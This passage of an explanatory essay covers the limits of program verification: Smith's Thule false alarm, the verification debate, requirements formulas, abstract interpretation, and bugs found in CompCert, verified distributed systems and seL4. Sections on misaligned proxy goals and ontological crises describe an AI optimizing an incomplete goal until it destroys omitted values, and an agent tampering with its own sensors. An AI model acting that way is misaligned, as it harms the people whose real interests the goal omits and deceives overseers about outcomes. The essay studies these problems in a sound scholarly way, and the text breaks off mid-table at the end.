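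The specification can also be too strict. If a customer puts a running toaster inside the refrigerator, or unplugs the refrigerator, the temperature will rise above 6 degrees. Nobody would blame the supplier, yet under the contract's wording the refrigerator has failed. To exclude such cases, the company would have to describe proper use, which means describing kitchens and customers as well as refrigerators.

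### Simulations and real tests

Engineers can also test a program on simulated cases, but Smith argues that a simulation tests the same link as a proof. A simulated patient in the dosing system absorbs the drug at whatever rate the domain model gives. Testing the program on a million such patients could expose a typing error in the program's formula, but not a mistake in the assumption that absorption depends on weight. A simulated sky without a moon would never have produced the Thule alarm. The main difference is that a simulation covers only particular cases, while a proof covers every case the model allows.

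This is true of simulations that the designers build from their own model. It is less true of tests on recorded signals, because recordings can contain things the designers never considered. A few nights of radar recordings from Thule might well have included a moonrise.

People usually trust a program because it has worked well for some time where they use it, and Smith regards a proof as extra insurance at best. He was especially worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American defence against nuclear missiles that could have been tested realistically only in a nuclear war. Its software would need an estimated ten million lines, while the longest programs anyone could then prove correct had several hundred.

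In another false alarm that Smith describes, an operator had loaded a training tape onto a spare computer, which then took over from the main one after a fault. The tape simulated a full-scale Soviet attack, and people briefly mistook it for a real one. The computer could not have told the simulation from a real attack by processing its input more carefully, because no program can respond differently to situations that give it identical inputs.

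Smith applied his argument to people too, because human reasoning also relies on partial models. He would have been as uneasy about a person deciding on a nuclear launch in a few seconds as about a computer doing the same, so he suggested that governments negotiate ways to slow down their weapons systems.

### The dispute over verification

Smith's paper came in the middle of a long argument among computer scientists about verification. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had started much of it with *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to one another and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. In their view, proofs about programs are too long and tedious for anyone to do this, so these proofs don't earn the same trust. They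 also pointed out that a program starts from somebody's informal wishes, and that the step from those wishes to a formal specification can't itself be formal.

Their main argument is weaker now that computers can check long proofs. People then need to trust the checking program, which can be small enough for experts to read. Their remark about informal wishes is unaffected, since a mechanical checker would have accepted the proof of the factoring program.

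The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He thought De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had confused whether people accept a proof with whether it is valid, and argued instead that no proof could guarantee what a physical computer will do, even in principle. On an abstract machine, the instruction `x = 2 + 3` leaves 5 in `x` by definition, so we can prove its result conclusively. On a physical machine, the same instruction leaves a certain pattern of voltages only if the chip works as expected. That is a claim about cause and effect, which only observation can support.

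Fetzer's article drew angry replies. Ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, wrote a joint letter calling it irresponsible and dangerous. They complained that he had attacked a claim researchers in the field did not make, since those researchers knew their proofs were about mathematical descriptions of machines. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought the public image of verification differed from what researchers privately believed.

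These replies concede Fetzer's main point but dispute whether anybody needed to hear it. Smith gives some reason to think people outside the field did. He reports that General Electric hoped to prove that its washing machine programs would have no bugs, because one serious bug could wipe out the profit on the machines.

Fetzer was worried about the gap between a program and the physical computer that runs it, which might, for example, have a broken chip. Smith was mainly concerned with the gap between the domain model and the world. At Thule, the computer could have run its program perfectly on flawless hardware and still have raised the alarm.

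Fetzer later identified two kinds of model in Smith's paper, the specification as a model of a problem and the program as a model of a possible solution. He added that programming languages are models too. A language that people find convenient, such as Lisp, describes an idealized computer, while low-level codes closer to the hardware describe a physical one. On Fetzer's account, programmers therefore depend on models inside other models.

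A proof about one layer may not hold for another. On an idealized computer that can store any whole number, adding 1 to a number always makes it larger. On a real computer that stores numbers in eight bits, the largest number is 255, and adding 1 to it may give 0.

### Ladkin's defence of verification

The most detailed answer to Smith is *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin. Ladkin agrees that a proof doesn't generally guarantee that a program will do what people intend, and notes that almost everyone in software engineering accepts this. But he denies that this limit follows from anything about models, and he thinks some systems can be proved to do what people require of them.

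Ladkin argues that leaving things out need not distort anything, contrary to Smith's claim that all abstraction does "violence" to its subject. He first distinguishes two things that Smith calls modelling. When engineers build a tenth-scale aeroplane for a wind tunnel, they make a separate object, which may differ from the real aeroplane in ways that matter. When someone counts five oranges in a bowl, the number is a fact about the bowl itself, and remains true even though it omits the oranges' colour. Likewise, a man who says his jacket is red says something true even if he doesn't mention its size.

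Ladkin also adapts one of the philosopher George Berkeley's arguments against John Locke. On a common reading, Locke thought that we perceive only ideas in our minds, which objects cause. Berkeley objected that we could then never find out whether the ideas resembled the objects. Similarly, if designers could know an aeroplane only through their model of it, they could not tell whether the model resembled an aeroplane. Since they can tell, he reasons, they must have some direct access to aeroplanes, and they could sometimes describe the aeroplane itself in the specification.

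Ladkin seems to be right that a statement can be incomplete and still true. "A missile returns radar echoes" is true even though it doesn't mention the moon. But the Thule alarm came from reasoning in the other direction, from echoes to missiles. "Echoes like these come from a missile" is true only if nothing else returns similar echoes, so leaving out the moon, which was harmless in the first statement, made this one false. A system that acts on its conclusions needs statements of the second kind.

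Ladkin would accept much of this. He divides a computer system into its requirements, its hardware and the "middleware" between them, which includes the software. In principle, engineers can prove that middleware meets its specification. He considers requirements the logical weak point and agrees with Smith that nobody can establish precisely whether a missile-warning system or a drug dispenser matches its users' intentions.

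His counterexamples come mostly from mathematics. The specification for a program that finds greatest common divisors can state exactly what people want, and there is no physical situation for it to misdescribe. Smith had already accepted that mathematics is a special case, so the two agree on most examples. They disagree about whether the mathematical cases are exceptions or evidence against the general claim.

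Ladkin also offers a way to handle the gap that Fetzer described. If a system must satisfy condition P when its hardware works, engineers can adopt the specification "either the hardware has failed or P". If P turns out to be false, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. This works only if people can recognize hardware failure independently of P. If "failed" just meant that P was false, every system would meet the specification.

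Ladkin treats human operators in the same way. Smith had warned that designers who can't predict people would fall back on specifying internal events, such as raising the voltage on a wire, and lose sight of what the system was for. Ladkin answers that designers can instead write a conditional specification, one that guarantees a certain result if the operators follow a stated procedure. Such a specification can be entirely rigorous, but the proof doesn't address whether the operators will follow the procedure.

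Smith asked whether we could sleep more easily if all such systems had proofs of correctness. He answered no, but Ladkin says that he certainly would sleep more easily. Sleeping somewhat more easily seems reasonable, since a proof for the warning system would have ruled out many ways of starting a war by accident, though not the false alarm caused by the moon.

### Stating the assumptions about the world

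Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave engineers a practical way to handle this problem in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They separated three kinds of statement. The *requirement* R describes how people want the world to be. The *domain assumptions* K describe how the world behaves whatever the computer does. The *specification* S describes how the computer should behave, using only things that it can sense or control. Engineers must then show that

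S, K ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows logically from those on its left. A proof of the form {P} C {Q} can establish that the program meets S. The new formula adds what must be true outside the computer if meeting S is to achieve what people want.

The traffic lights in Smith's paper make a good example. Suppose two roads cross, each has one light, and both lights start out red:

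| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| R | Vehicles from different roads are never in the junction at the same time. |
| S | The controller turns a light green only when the other light has been red for at least four seconds. |
| K1 | Vehicles enter the junction only when their own light is green. |
| K2 | A vehicle that enters the junction leaves it in less than four seconds. |

The requirement follows from the other three statements:

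1. Suppose the light on the north–south road turns red at noon. By K1, no more vehicles enter from that road.
2. By K2, any vehicle that entered from that road before noon is out of the junction by four seconds past.
3. By S, the light on the east–west road can't turn green before four seconds past noon. By K1, no vehicle enters from that road until then.
4. The same reasoning applies when the lights change the other way, so vehicles from the two roads never meet.

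Smith once saw a tractor that was only halfway across a junction when the other light turned green. Suppose the junction is 20 metres across and the tractor enters at 2.5 metres per second, just before its light turns red. Four seconds later it has covered 10 metres, and the other road has a green light. The proof is still valid and the controller has satisfied S, but K2 is false because the tractor needs eight seconds to cross.

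The engineers can therefore use the formula to find what to change. They could lengthen the interval to eight seconds, but that would delay every driver and still not protect a slower tractor or a car that breaks down. Or they could install a metal detector in the junction and rewrite S and K2. S would also require the controller to wait until the detector shows that the junction is empty, and K2 would become "the detector responds to every vehicle in the junction".

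R also follows from the new statements, and the tractor is safe. But the detector may miss a bicycle, so the engineers have replaced a false assumption about speed with a false one about metal. They may have made the junction much safer, since a detector protects every slow vehicle that contains enough metal, but the second proof still depends on assumptions about the world, as the first did.

The formula also allows worthless proofs. If the domain assumptions contradict one another or the specification, every requirement follows, including absurd ones. Engineers could also assume R itself and prove it in one line. Zave and Jackson therefore did not consider a valid proof sufficient. Someone also has to check that the assumptions are consistent with the specification and true of the place where the system will run. The second check involves observing the traffic there.

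The statements also depend on people agreeing what words such as "vehicle" and "junction" refer to. If the engineers count bicycles as vehicles, K2 is false. If they don't, K2 may be true, but R no longer protects cyclists. Zave and Jackson ask engineers to explain in ordinary language how to recognize what each basic term stands for. Those explanations are informal, so they don't remove the step that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought could not be formal.

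The designers of the Thule system would have needed an assumption like "only a missile produces echoes like these". A reviewer who saw it written down might have thought of the moon. But a written assumption only gives reviewers a claim to challenge, and they still have to think of the exceptions themselves. The planners had already considered meteors, and the moon still set off an alarm.

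## What a program cannot do with partial information

The computer at Thule had only radar echoes as input. If the moon and a group of missiles gave it the same readings, any program that raised the alarm for missiles would also raise it for the moon. Smith claims that every model is partial. For a program that has to choose an action, we can go further and work out exactly which tasks this makes impossible, and sometimes how often the best possible program will fail.

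### When one observation calls for two actions

Let *w* be a state of the world and *o*(*w*) the observation the program receives in that state, which can include everything it has received and stored so far. A program is a rule *p* that assigns an action to each observation. Let *R*(*w*) be the set of right actions in state *w*, meaning those that do what people intend.

The program does what people intend in every state if *p*(*o*(*w*)) belongs to *R*(*w*) for every *w*. Such a program exists if and only if, for each observation, some one action is right in all the states that produce it. The proof is short:

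1. Suppose such a program exists, and take any observation *x*. The program responds with the same action, *p*(*x*), in every state that produces *x*. Since the program is never wrong, *p*(*x*) is right in all of those states.
2. Now suppose that for each observation some action is right in all the states that produce it. Let *p* assign that action to the observation. Whatever state the world is in, the program's action is right there, because that state is one of those that produce the observation.

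If no action is right in all the states that produce an observation, every action the program might pick is wrong in at least one of them. This is true however fast the program runs and however it reasons, so neither a faster computer nor choosing at random can help.

Researchers who study networks of computers use a closely related result. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) gives the example of a cash machine that must pay out only to customers with good credit. To meet this requirement, the machine must pay out only when it *knows* the credit is good, meaning that the credit is good in every situation the machine can't distinguish from the present one. *Silence* (2018) applies the same reasoning to computers that must all commit to a transaction or all abort it. One computer can't safely commit if its information is consistent with another computer aborting.

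### The lowest possible error rate

Smith's traffic lights, which could keep cyclists waiting for a long time, fail the condition. Suppose the light on a side road should turn green if a vehicle is waiting and stay red otherwise. Its metal detector reports "metal" for a car and "no metal" for both a bicycle and an empty road. When the controller decides, the side road is empty 70 percent of the time, has a car waiting 27 percent of the time, and has a bicycle waiting 3 percent.

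There are two observations and two actions, so only four programs are possible:

| If "metal" | If "no metal" | Wrong for | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | red | bicycles | 3% |
| red | red | cars and bicycles | 30% |
| green | green | empty roads | 70% |
| red | green | cars and empty roads | 97% |

With more observations, there would be too many programs to list, but we can find the best one by choosing the action most likely to be right for each observation. The lowest achievable error rate is

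1 − Σₓ maxₐ P(*o*(*w*) = *x* and *a* ∈ *R*(*w*))

where the sum covers every observation *x*, and the maximum is over the available actions *a*. Here it is 1 − (0.27 + 0.70) = 0.03.

The first program errs only 3 percent of the time, but it leaves every cyclist waiting. If the designers decide that stranding a cyclist is 30 times as bad as stopping the main road for nobody, its average penalty is 0.03 × 30 = 0.9. A program that always gives the side road a green light has an average penalty of only 0.7, so the designers would do better to replace the detector with a timer.

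### Analyses that err on the safe side

The traffic controller has to choose red or green, but a program that checks other programs for errors can also report a *possible* error whenever it can't rule one out. These warnings may waste an engineer's time, but a checker that issues them never declares a faulty program free of errors.

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published *abstract interpretation*, a general method for building such checkers. These checkers replace the exact values in a program with a coarser description that is certain to include them. One simple description is an interval, which records only the lowest and highest values a variable might have.

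Suppose the drug-dosing program splits each daily dose between morning and evening:

`dose = 2 * weight`

`morning = dose / 2`

`evening = dose - morning`

If patients weigh between 40 and 120 kilograms, the checker calculates these intervals:

| Variable | Checker's interval (mg) | Values that can occur (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| `dose` | 80 to 240 | 80 to 240 |
| `morning` | 40 to 120 | 40 to 120 |
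| `evening` | −40 to 200 | 40 to 120 |

The checker computes the lower end of `evening` by subtracting the largest morning dose from the smallest daily dose, and the upper end by subtracting the smallest morning dose from the largest daily dose. These combinations never occur, because the morning dose is always half the daily dose, but the intervals don't record that relation.

The checker correctly rules out an evening dose above 200 milligrams for every patient in the range. If the engineers ask whether the dose can be negative, it gives a false alarm. It can't miss an unacceptable dose, because its interval contains every value that the program can produce.

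The checker can use the same idea to analyze a loop without running it. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and the program adds 1 as long as the counter is below 100. The checker looks for an interval that includes the starting value and that another round can't enlarge. One calculation shows that the interval from 0 to 100 works for every round, since adding 1 to a whole number from 0 to 99 gives a number from 1 to 100.

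Cousot's introduction to the method, *Abstract Interpretation*, explains that no checker can always finish and catch every error without ever giving a false alarm. This follows from undecidability, the mathematical result that no single procedure can answer certain questions about all programs. Engineers can still build checkers that give few or no false alarms for particular kinds of program, and companies have used them.

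The guarantee depends on a formal description of the machine. In the method Cousot (2000) describes, designers begin with a mathematical model of everything the computer system might do and then approximate that model. If the model allows numbers of any size, the checker will calculate that a 130-kilogram patient gets 260 milligrams. A real machine that stores numbers in eight bits might record 4 instead, which lies outside the checker's interval. A model of eight-bit arithmetic would prevent that mistake.

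No model of the machine would detect that the nurse had entered the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. A 50-kilogram patient weighs 110 pounds, and 110 is in the permitted range, so the resulting dose is also within the checker's interval.

### The qualification problem

Writing down everything that has to be true for an ordinary action to succeed is much harder than writing down all the rules of eight-bit arithmetic. The AI researcher John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription* (1980). To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, someone needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However many such conditions a programmer lists, anyone can think of another.

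McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Someone who hears the puzzle suggests walking to a bridge upstream. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording doesn't exclude any of this, yet most people never consider it.

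McCarthy's proposal was to let a program assume that the boat will work unless something prevents it, and that nothing prevents it except what the known facts imply. He called this *circumscription*. Let P(*x*) mean that *x* prevents the crossing, and let A(P) be what the program knows about such obstacles. For any other description Φ, the program may then assume

A(Φ) ∧ ∀*x*(Φ(*x*) → P(*x*)) → ∀*x*(P(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

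In words, if Φ fits the known facts and covers only obstacles, then it covers every obstacle. Suppose the program knows only that a certain leak prevents the crossing. Let Φ(*x*) mean "*x* is that leak". Then Φ fits the known facts and covers only obstacles, so the program concludes that the leak is the only obstacle.

Under circumscription, a program withdraws its conclusion about the leak when it learns that the oars are missing. McCarthy thought people reason in much the same way. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise to a valid argument never removes its conclusion.

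Circumscription lets a program act on an incomplete list of conditions, but it doesn't supply the missing ones. If a sound boat and one with a hidden leak look the same to the program, it will set out in either. McCarthy accepted this limit, writing that circumscription works like a rule of inference in a puzzle but only produces conjectures in life.

He also doubted that probabilities would solve the problem, because we usually settle on the normal case before we have thought of sea monsters, let alone estimated how likely they are. The same doubt applies to the traffic light's error rate. The 3 percent figure is exact for a world of cars, bicycles and empty roads, but the designers may not have thought of a rider on a horse.

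### Goals that leave something out

So far the designers have known what they wanted, but a goal can be as incomplete as a description of the world. A program that pursues an incomplete goal hard may sacrifice whatever the goal omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which this must happen.

In one model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and their *utility* rises with each one. A robot receives a substitute goal, or *proxy*, that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The robot keeps changing the world until its proxy score is as close as possible to the maximum.

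Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

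| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, but the system ends up worse than it began. The damage is limited here because the square of a negative number is positive, so lowering diversity below zero would no longer free resources. In the general theorem, however, lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources.

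The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that, for every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with utility at least *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below *u*. This can happen when every attribute has diminishing returns. The second assumption is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both assumptions hold, the robot ends up with utility no higher than *u*, however low *u* is.

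The proof considers the states with utility at least *u*:

1. Because the set is compact, one of these states has the highest proxy score in the set.
2. Starting from that state, the robot could lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy mentions. This gives a higher proxy score.
3. The new state must have utility below *u*, since no state with utility of at least *u* has a higher proxy score than the first.
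4. The robot keeps improving its proxy score, so it eventually passes the best score available with utility of at least *u*, and utility falls below *u*.

This doesn't show that every incomplete goal leads to disaster. A company might stop adjusting its recommendations long before the end of the table, and some omitted attributes may not compete with revenue at all. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon utility begins to fall.

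Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But the qualification problem arises again here, because the rule is hard to enforce when nobody has a complete list of those attributes.

The other is for the person to update the proxy regularly. At each update, they include the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is how much utility a small increase adds relative to the resources it uses. In the example, an attribute with value *s* has sensitivity 1/(2*s*). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is good. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designers should stop.

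This guarantees improvement only if the robot changes the world little between updates. The robot must also be *efficient*, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as its gains require. An inefficient robot might destroy much diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The person also has to see the whole state of the world and know what they value in it.

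### Goals whose terms disappear

A goal may also stop making sense when the program's model improves. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. It models the world with classical physics and defines its goal by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them. The agent can then predict the world better but cannot tell which predicted outcomes are good.

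De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. He proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, then scoring those states with the old goal. The translation should make the two models' predictions about the agent's movements and observations match as closely as possible.

He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation his program found was approximately:

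| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal gives a score of 1 to cell 4 and 0 to the others, so under the translation only the new cell 5 scores 1. The agent goes to the right-hand end, as we would expect. If its goal had been to stand in the old cell 2, the new cell 2 would score 1 and the new cell 3 would score about a half. It is unclear whether its designers wanted that, and they may never have had an intention about a fifth cell.

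The cleaning robot's map couldn't distinguish the kitchen from the study, but de Blanc's agent can tell the ends of the corridor apart because both models share the same sensors and movements. De Blanc calls his method makeshift and too slow for large models.

Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings could avoid the problem, because the readings keep their form when the model changes. De Blanc objects that people care about the world outside, and that an agent with such a goal might tamper with its sensors. For example, an agent whose only goal was a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could warm the thermometer in its hand.

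*Natural Latents* (2025) treats translation more generally, considering two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. It gives conditions that guarantee one agent's concepts can be worked out from the other's. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee is approximate too. Designers who wanted to rely on it would still have to show that the concepts in their goal meet the conditions.

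### Whether the world is too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from the limits of models, arguing in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that a machine as intelligent as a person is mathematically impossible. (This is the philosopher Barry Smith, not Brian Cantwell Smith.) They argue that a computer can do only what a mathematical model describes, and that human intelligence belongs to a *complex system*, which mathematics can't model well enough.

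Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on its context, whose parts change how they interact, and whose range of possible states keeps changing. Such a system is also *non-ergodic*, so averages over its past behaviour are not a reliable guide to what it will do. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a machine can imitate such a system only partially, as a weather forecast imitates the weather. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) adds that faster computers would make no difference, because they would still lack an adequate model.

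Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully or that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the stronger claim, but Rapaport argues that their evidence supports only the weaker one. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no comparable proof. Instead, they cite physicists who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever exist.

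Rapaport also questions whether a machine needs a full model. People drive cars, hold conversations and deal with emergencies using partial models, and they sometimes fail. A balloonist can fly without tracking the atoms in the balloon. Rapaport quotes Brian Cantwell Smith's view that thinking has to be partial to work at all, so the argument for limits on what a proof can show is also an argument against requiring a perfect model.

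Landgrebe and Barry Smith have answered that they never required perfection. In their view, we can't model even a parrot's ability to deal with a new situation at any level of accuracy. This makes their position harder to refute with examples of human error, but it also requires them to say how accurate a model must be for a given task and why no program could be that accurate.

To succeed, a program needs to distinguish only those states that call for different actions. For example, a forecaster who can't predict individual gusts may still know that a storm will make sailing dangerous tomorrow, which is enough for a sailor to decide to stay ashore.

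Their predictions about language also look wrong now. They thought it impossible to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably did this in 2023, though without understanding what it was saying. I think he is right that they haven't shown general machine intelligence to be impossible, but his reply doesn't show that it is possible. Even a machine with human-level abilities would make mistakes wherever its observations were insufficient.

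### Sensing, feedback and asking people

A new sensor reduces errors if it distinguishes states that require different actions. Suppose the traffic engineers add a camera that recognizes 90 percent of bicycles and mistakes an empty road for a bicycle 1 percent of the time. The controller gives a green light if either device reports a vehicle. It misses a bicycle in 0.3 percent of its decisions and stops main-road traffic unnecessarily in 0.7 percent, so the error rate falls from 3 percent to 1 percent. A camera that reported only the colours of cars would add information but leave the error rate at 3 percent.

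Feedback helps when small errors grow. Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that predictions about a complex system drift exponentially away from reality. If an error of one metre doubles every second, it will exceed a kilometre after ten seconds. But if the program measures its position to within a metre every second and starts again from the new measurement, the error never exceeds two metres. Feedback doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible or the program can't recover from it. The taxi-route networks trained on shortest routes usually failed after a few detours, even though the streets had not changed.

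Asking people can supply information that no sensor provides. A button at the traffic light would let cyclists report that they are waiting, whatever their bicycles are made of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updates do something similar for goals, since the person notices that diversity is falling even though the proxy doesn't measure it. But a program can ask only about possibilities it can represent, and the person who answers has a partial model too.

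In Smith's account of the Thule alarm, the officers doubted the warning partly because they knew where Khrushchev was. The computer could not have learned this from its radar, and a system that launched missiles automatically would have had only the radar echoes to act on.

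## What failures of verified and deployed systems show

When Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness*, people could prove only short programs correct, so he had to argue mostly from how proofs work. Engineers have since verified a compiler, an operating-system kernel and several distributed systems, and other researchers have searched some of these for faults. If Smith was right, most of the remaining faults should be in the specifications and in assumptions about the environment rather than in the parts the proofs cover.

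### Random programs and a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. If it makes a mistake, even a program with a valid proof can go wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, looked for such mistakes in compilers for the language C:

1. Their tool, Csmith, writes a random C program that ends by printing a number calculated from the final values of its variables.
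2. Several compilers translate the program, and the researchers run every translation.
3. If the printed numbers differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake. The researchers assume that the majority is right.

The C standard gives no meaning to 191 kinds of operation, and in 52 other cases it lets the compiler choose. Csmith has to avoid programs whose results depend on either, because correct compilers could disagree about them. Comparing compilers would also miss a mistake that they all shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

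"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing, during which more than 325 bugs were reported to 11 teams of compiler developers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve what a program does.

Six of CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, which the proof did not cover. One involved this line:

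`return -1 <= (1 && x);`

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the result should be 1, but CompCert's translation returned 0. The 32-bit pattern for −1 also represents 4,294,967,295 when the programmer has ruled out negative numbers. The front end had interpreted the bits the wrong way, and no proof about the later stages could reveal that.

Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one PowerPC instruction, and CompCert generated that instruction with −44,432, which doesn't fit. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject such an instruction, and in this case it did.

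The other compilers had many bugs in their middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could no longer find a mistranslation in the newest version, though the same tests had found mistranslations in every other compiler. Csmith's programs contained no fractions, text strings or functions that call themselves, so the result doesn't extend to programs that use them.

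### Three verified distributed systems

A compiler's surroundings are fairly simple. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that have to cope with unreliable networks and disks: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which follow a *protocol*, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Programmers find such protocols very hard to implement correctly.

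The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a program duplicated and reordered messages and simulated disk errors. They looked specifically for errors in the protocols, and spent more than eight months on the search. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server erased its old backup before safely writing the new one |
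| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the program that checks proofs had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed one request to take effect twice |
| Protocol | 0 | |

One of Chapar's bugs shows how a valid proof can fail to protect users. Suppose Ann's page first shows "no question yet", and she replaces this with a question. Bob reads it and posts an answer. The network then delivers Ann's first message again to the server that Carol uses. Carol sees Bob's answer, but Ann's page shows "no question yet". Chapar was supposed to prevent this, but its algorithm assumed a reliable network, and Chapar sent messages by a method that can duplicate or lose them. The developers correctly replied that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the bug was a false domain assumption.

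IronFleet's specification didn't cover repeated requests. A user who gets no reply may send a request again, so IronFleet's programmers had written code that ignores repeats. Fonseca and colleagues switched this code off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. Someone who asked the altered version to add 1 to a counter might find that it had added 2. The developers said they already knew about this gap, and that their definition of the property they had proved didn't cover repeats. Fonseca and colleagues still called it a bug, because most people who build on such a system expect each request to take effect once.

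The bug in the verification tool could have been the most damaging. When the proof-checking program crashed, the tool reported that the software had passed, even if the software contained a plainly false statement. IronFleet's package also included incompatible files that made the proof-checking program crash.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, with at least one in each system. They do not compare the total numbers, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. They also left the operating system and hardware out of their search, which helps explain why they found so many bugs close to the verified code. That can't explain why they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, because they were looking for protocol bugs.

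Their explanation is that a fault can survive in verified code only if the programmer makes an error and the specification or the tools have a gap that lets that particular error through. A mistake in the connecting code can survive without such a gap. Together with the CompCert results, this is good evidence that proofs remove most faults from the parts they cover. The remaining risk is mainly in the specification, the tools and the assumptions about everything else.

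### What the seL4 proof assumes

Smith might have been more comfortable with a proof whose developers published a list of its assumptions. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have done this. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory, so an error in it can affect everything else on the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these:

| Assumption | What could make it false |
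|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct | A programming error in those lines |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state | A programming error there |
| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | A faulty chip, or a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory |
| No device writes directly to memory in a harmful way | A network card that overwrites part of the kernel |
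| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | A program that infers a secret from how long an operation takes |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model doesn't include timing. The proof that secrets don't leak is still valid, but it applies only to the channels in the model. The assumption about devices leaves work for whoever builds a product with seL4. For example, if the product has a network card that can write to memory directly, its builders have to either verify or trust the software that controls the card.

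Engineers can shorten such a list of assumptions. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct. For some processors, automatic tools now prove that the compiler's output matches the source code, so users no longer need to trust the compiler. The developers think that they could in theory remove any of the other specific assumptions, but that some assumption about the physical world will always remain, which is consistent with Fetzer's view.

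seL4 also warns that users may expect things of the kernel that nobody has proved. A hospital could run its dosing program on seL4 and be fairly confident that no other program would alter a patient's stored weight. The nurse could still type it in pounds.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw, left the end of the runway at about 130 kilometres an hour and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. The aircraft had three ways of slowing down: spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift; reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust; and wheel brakes. Its computers allowed the pilots to use each one only under certain conditions, presumably because a spoiler or reverser that came on in flight could cause a crash. The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on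 the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the conditions:

| System | Condition for working |
|---|---|
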